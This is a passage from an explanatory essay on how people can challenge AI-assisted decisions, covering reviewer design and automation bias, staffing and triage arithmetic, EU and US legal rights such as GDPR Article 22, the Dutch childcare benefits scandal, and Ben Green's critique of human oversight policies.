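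Checking a refusal before it takes effect avoids some of this problem. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a tool that can examine each rejection as software makes it and send suspicious ones to a person before they become final. The tool looks for signs that protected characteristics lowered an applicant's score, so it would miss a false rule that applied equally to everyone.

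The order in which the reviewer sees the evidence also matters. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found in a 2022 study of 19 veterinary radiologists that those who recorded a provisional opinion before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. Recording an opinion first protects independent judgement, but it can lead people to reject good advice. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer explanations from language models made people more confident in an answer even when the extra length didn't make it more accurate. For a benefits challenge, the reviewer should read the applicant's account and the rules, write down a provisional decision, and only then open the assistant's answer and its stated reasons. If the provisional decision differs from the assistant's answer, the reviewer should explain why before closing the case.

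The applicant also needs reasons she can use. A common kind of explanation, called a counterfactual, describes the smallest change that would have altered the result. If she were told "You would be eligible if you did not receive another benefit," she could look for that exclusion in the rules and find that it didn't exist. But "You would be eligible if your income were £200 lower" would not help her check whether the office had calculated her income correctly. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues more generally that common explanation methods give people only limited insight into whether a decision was correct, even when people also draw on their own intuitions.

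If an official made the final decision on the assistant's recommendation, the user can challenge both the recommendation and the official's use of it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that she would also need to know how the official used the recommendation. The official may have misused a good recommendation or made up for a bad one, so the office's letter should give the official's reasons as well as the model's.

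The last choice is where she can appeal if the reviewer also gets it wrong. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) recommends that private companies set up a separate internal appeal unit, with further appeal to an ombudsman, tribunal or regulator, and that public agencies offer administrative or judicial review based on the record. An appeal to the manager who approved the prompt would be much less credible, even if he were fair.

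### How many reviewers does a service need?

A large AI service might produce a million outputs a day. If users challenge 0.1% of them and each review takes 15 minutes, the daily work is

1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.25 hours = 250 hours.

If each person reviews for six hours a day, 250 hours of daily work takes 42 people. They can do 252 hours, which leaves only two spare. If challenges rise by 20% for one day, 48 hours of work will be left over, and the team will need 24 working days to catch up. With 46 people, the same surge would leave 24 hours of work, which they could clear the next day. These figures don't account for holidays, sickness or training.

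The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Fifteen minutes may be enough to judge whether a post broke a platform's rules, but a benefits reviewer has to read a case file and may need to phone the applicant. At two hours per review, the service would need 334 reviewers. If it made its complaint button easier to find and challenges rose to 1%, it would need 417 even at 15 minutes each. A low challenge rate is poor evidence that a service is accurate, because a company could also halve the number of challenges, and employ 21 fewer reviewers, by making the button harder to find.

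The cost of human review is a weaker excuse for the benefits office. With 5,000 questions a day and the same 0.1% rate, it would receive five challenges a day. Two reviewers could handle them even if each challenge took two hours.

When challenges arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, someone has to decide which to review first, and each way of ordering them delays a different group of people.

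| Order of review | What it does well | Whom it delays wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Date received | Is simple and hard to manipulate | People with urgent problems who filed late |
| Urgency | Reaches people who may lose their home or medicine | People who struggle to describe their hardship, and everyone whose case never becomes urgent |
| Predicted chance of reversal | Corrects more mistakes per hour | People whose kind of complaint past reviewers wrongly rejected |
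| Model uncertainty, or disagreement between models | Needs no record of past reviews | People affected by an error that every model makes confidently |
| Groups of similar cases | Lets one finding settle many complaints | People whose case differs from the rest of the group |

Suppose 100 challenges arrive, 30 of them are justified, and reviewers have time for 40. Taking them by date would correct about 12 mistakes. A program that predicts which decisions will be reversed might place 24 of the justified challenges in the first 40, doubling the number of mistakes corrected. But if the other six concern a small allowance that rarely appeared in past reviews, the program may put such cases last every day. The office can prevent this by raising a case's priority the longer it waits, and by choosing perhaps a tenth of cases at random. Reviewers shouldn't see the program's prediction, because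 it could influence their decision.

For the applicant, urgency is the right first test because she could lose her home if the decision comes late. Grouping similar complaints would help after that. If three people complained about the same allowance in one week, a reviewer who saw their cases together might suspect a problem with the prompt sooner.

### Europe's right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) notes that the contract and consent exceptions explicitly entitle the person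 to contest the decision with a human being. The exception for decisions authorised by law, which a public benefits office would most likely use, requires only suitable safeguards, so the applicant's right to a human reviewer might depend on her country's legislation.

An office can't escape Article 22 just by having an official issue the final decision. The leading case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores banks use to decide on loans. Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* describes the EU Court of Justice's ruling of 7 December 2023, which treated the score itself as an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. A commentary on Mondaq adds that a person's involvement counts only if it rests on real reflection and deliberation. By that reasoning, an official who copied "ineligible" from the assistant into a letter might not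 have made the decision.

The same court decided in February 2025 what people can find out about such decisions. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts that a phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check, although her credit score was good. According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, the company responsible has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her personal data it used and how. A complicated formula would not be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

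In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over the French drivers' complaint. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software suspended drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. But Uber says, in a report carried by Euronext, that suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. Uber has appealed, so the courts may still change the outcome. In a separate 2023 case, an Amsterdam appeal court found that human involvement in some of Uber's dismissals was little more than symbolic.

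National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* draws from the fine a practical test of whether the reviewer has enough information, authority and ability to depart from the system's recommendation. In the applicant's case, an official who could see only the assistant's answer would have too little information, and a help-desk worker would have too little authority.

The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in 2025 as part of a plan to simplify EU digital law. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reported that an early compromise between member states appeared to drop the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October. Talks with the European Parliament will begin only after its members agree on their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules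 promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until the two sides agree on a new law, the existing Article 22 applies.

Britain has already loosened its version of the rules on automated decisions. Mills & Reeve explain that since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can rely on their legitimate interests to justify more of these decisions. Organisations must still tell people about the decisions and give them a way to contest them, including a human review.

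### Rights under newer laws

The EU AI Act instead regulates the system before anyone complains. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. For benefits systems, the Digital Omnibus delayed both this duty and the logging duties until 2 December 2027.

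Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision based on such a system the right to a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. She would still have to use another law to get a new decision. Article 86's starting date is also less clear than Article 14's. The delay covers the chapter that defines high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in a different chapter, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The right is hard to enforce while the definition it depends on is postponed, so the applicant may in practice have to wait until December 2027.

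The most detailed appeal rules in EU law protect social media users. Under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, all but the smallest online platforms must give users at least six months to challenge moderation decisions free of charge, and may not decide these complaints by automated means alone. Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified independent body, which should normally decide within 90 days, though its decisions aren't binding on the platform. Neither article covers a benefits office, and Article 22 of the GDPR would give the applicant a less precisely defined appeal.

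Americans' rights to challenge automated decisions vary by state. From 1 January 2027, California will require businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing, to let people opt out. In many cases a business can avoid this by letting people appeal to someone with the authority to overturn the decision. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have given people an appeal with human review where technically feasible, but lawmakers postponed it and then moved to replace it with a narrower law from 2027. California's rules do not cover public agencies, so someone refused a public benefit there would rely mainly on hearing rights that long predate AI.

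### What reversal rates can show

Platforms provide most of the available figures on appeals. According to the European Commission, EU users challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in roughly two years, and platforms reversed about 30% of them. The independent bodies set up under Article 21 overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they closed in the first half of 2025. An appeal is therefore often worth making, but these rates don't measure how often platforms are wrong across all decisions, because people choose which ones to challenge. A reversal also doesn't always show that the platform made a mistake, since Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies, decides in the user's favour if the platform fails to supply the disputed content.

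YouTube's figures from 2020 are more informative because the company changed how it moderated videos that year. With fewer human moderators during the pandemic, it let software remove more videos without human review. Between the first and second quarters, appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000, and the share that succeeded rose from about 25% to about 50%. This suggests the software made more mistakes, as YouTube had expected. However, users appealed fewer than 3% of the 11.4 million removals, so nobody outside YouTube could tell how many of the rest were wrong.

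Appeal rates are often low even when people have a strong case. KFF, an American health research organisation, found that in private plans within Medicare, the public health programme mainly for older people, patients and doctors appealed against 11.7% of refusals to approve treatment in advance in 2023. Insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the appealed refusals. Most of those decisions may not have involved AI. Patients and benefits applicants who are ill or don't know their rights may accept a wrong refusal.

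The reversal rate reveals little about the overall error rate, as the earlier service with a million daily outputs shows. If reviewers uphold 300 of the 1,000 daily challenges, the service made at least 300 mistakes, or 0.03% of its outputs. The other 999,000 outputs could in principle all be right or all be wrong. To find out, the company has to check a random sample of answers that nobody challenged. If 20 out of 1,000 are wrong, the error rate is about 2%, give or take roughly one percentage point. The service would then be making around 20,000 mistakes a day and correcting 300. At 15 minutes per answer, checking the sample would take the company's reviewers about one day.

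The reversal rate also depends on the reviewers. If they accept the machine's output too readily, fewer challenges will succeed and the service will look more accurate than it is.

### Do reviewers notice the machine's mistakes?

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when they should not. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured it in 2023 by showing 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. When the rating was correct, the least experienced radiologists got about 80% of the cases right and the most experienced about 82%. When the rating was wrong, those figures fell to 20% and 46%.

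Language models can have a similar effect. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, which they were free to ignore. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which included checking its answers. Half of the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and they scored an average of 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others. The trial was small, and a written case is easier to assess than a patient, but the result is a poor sign for offices that plan to rely on a training course.

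Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found no such bias in public administration in three Dutch experiments published in 2023, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, they followed advice more readily when it matched ethnic stereotypes, whichever source it came from. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because they took part soon after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits. These results don't contradict the medical studies, because people may trust wrong advice from any source.

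All these experiments tested people making a first decision. A reviewer of challenges knows that someone disputes the answer and may have new facts, which should make mistakes easier to see. But a reviewer who has rejected 30 weak complaints in a row may expect the next one to be weak too. The office can measure how often reviewers catch mistakes by mixing old cases with known answers into the queue. If 50 of them contain a mistake and reviewers find 35, they are catching 70%. The test should also include cases in which the assistant was right, because otherwise a reviewer who reversed everything would get a perfect score. Alfrink and colleagues recommend comparing human decisions with fully automated ones, because biased reviewers can make results worse.

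Interface design can reduce the problem. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the software made them think first, for example by having them make their own decision before seeing the advice. They also liked these designs least. A manager who judged the review software by staff satisfaction might therefore remove the features that reduced reliance on wrong advice.

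### The Dutch childcare benefits case

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how people can object for years without reaching anyone who will change the outcome. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model to score benefit applications by risk, and one factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that these officials received no information about why the model had given an application a high score, so they had little basis for questioning it.

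The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. A missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could lead it to reclaim a whole year's childcare benefit, and some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Parents could object and go to court, but until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law, so a parent could follow every procedure correctly and still lose the appeal.

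In 2017 one of the authority's lawyers, Sandra Palmen, advised that it had acted wrongly in a group of cases and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not follow her advice. That same year, the national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of 232 families. A parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later.

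The model helped choose whom to investigate, but harsh rules and officials' own fraud investigations caused much of the harm. A clearer explanation of each risk score would have helped the officials who checked the applications, but it would not have stopped them from reclaiming a full year's benefit over a small mistake. Reviewers also need the power to report that a rule or a whole method is producing unfair results, and someone senior must be required to respond.

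Niu uses the Dutch case and Robodebt to warn against treating a lack of public complaints as a sign of safety. Both countries had advanced digital administrations, and the harm built up for a long time with little public attention. In Niu's data, countries with better online public services were less likely to have any AI failure listed in a public incident database. Capable governments may make fewer mistakes, or their mistakes may be harder to see, and ten countries are too few to tell which.

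### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, argues that promising human review can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that most rely on oversight that people perform badly. Research shows that people often can't tell when an algorithm is wrong, and that they override good advice as well as bad. Yet having a human reviewer reassures the public and makes it easier for an agency to adopt a system it could not otherwise defend. If the system then harms someone, the agency can blame the official who approved the output, while the managers who bought the system and the company that built it escape responsibility.

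In the benefits office, a manager could answer criticism of the assistant by pointing out that anyone can ask for a review. If only one in 50 wrongly refused people asks for one, the other 49 would still go without money, even if the reviewers were excellent. The manager might also use the reviewers as a reason to skip the tests that would have caught the faulty prompt.

Green's evidence is strongest for officials who approve a machine's recommendations as they arrive. It bears less directly on appeals, where the person affected can supply facts that the machine never had. Green wants agencies to stop using human oversight to justify systems they have not shown to be suitable. He doesn't propose abolishing the review, which would leave the applicant worse off.

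His alternative is institutional oversight, in two stages. An agency that wants to use an algorithm must first show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public and its representatives then review the agency's case and must approve it before the agency can use the algorithm. This would take longer than adding a reviewer to a finished system, and it could fail if the agency chose easy tests or few people took part in the public review.

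The benefits office could meet the first stage with the tests already described. Before launch, it would give its reviewers cases containing known mistakes and publish how many they found. After launch, it would publish the error rate from random samples alongside the number of challenges and reversals. It should also set a limit in advance, such as a 1% rate of wrong refusals. If the samples exceed that limit, the head of the review team should have the power to stop the assistant from telling people they are ineligible. A person would then answer those questions until the office fixed the fault.
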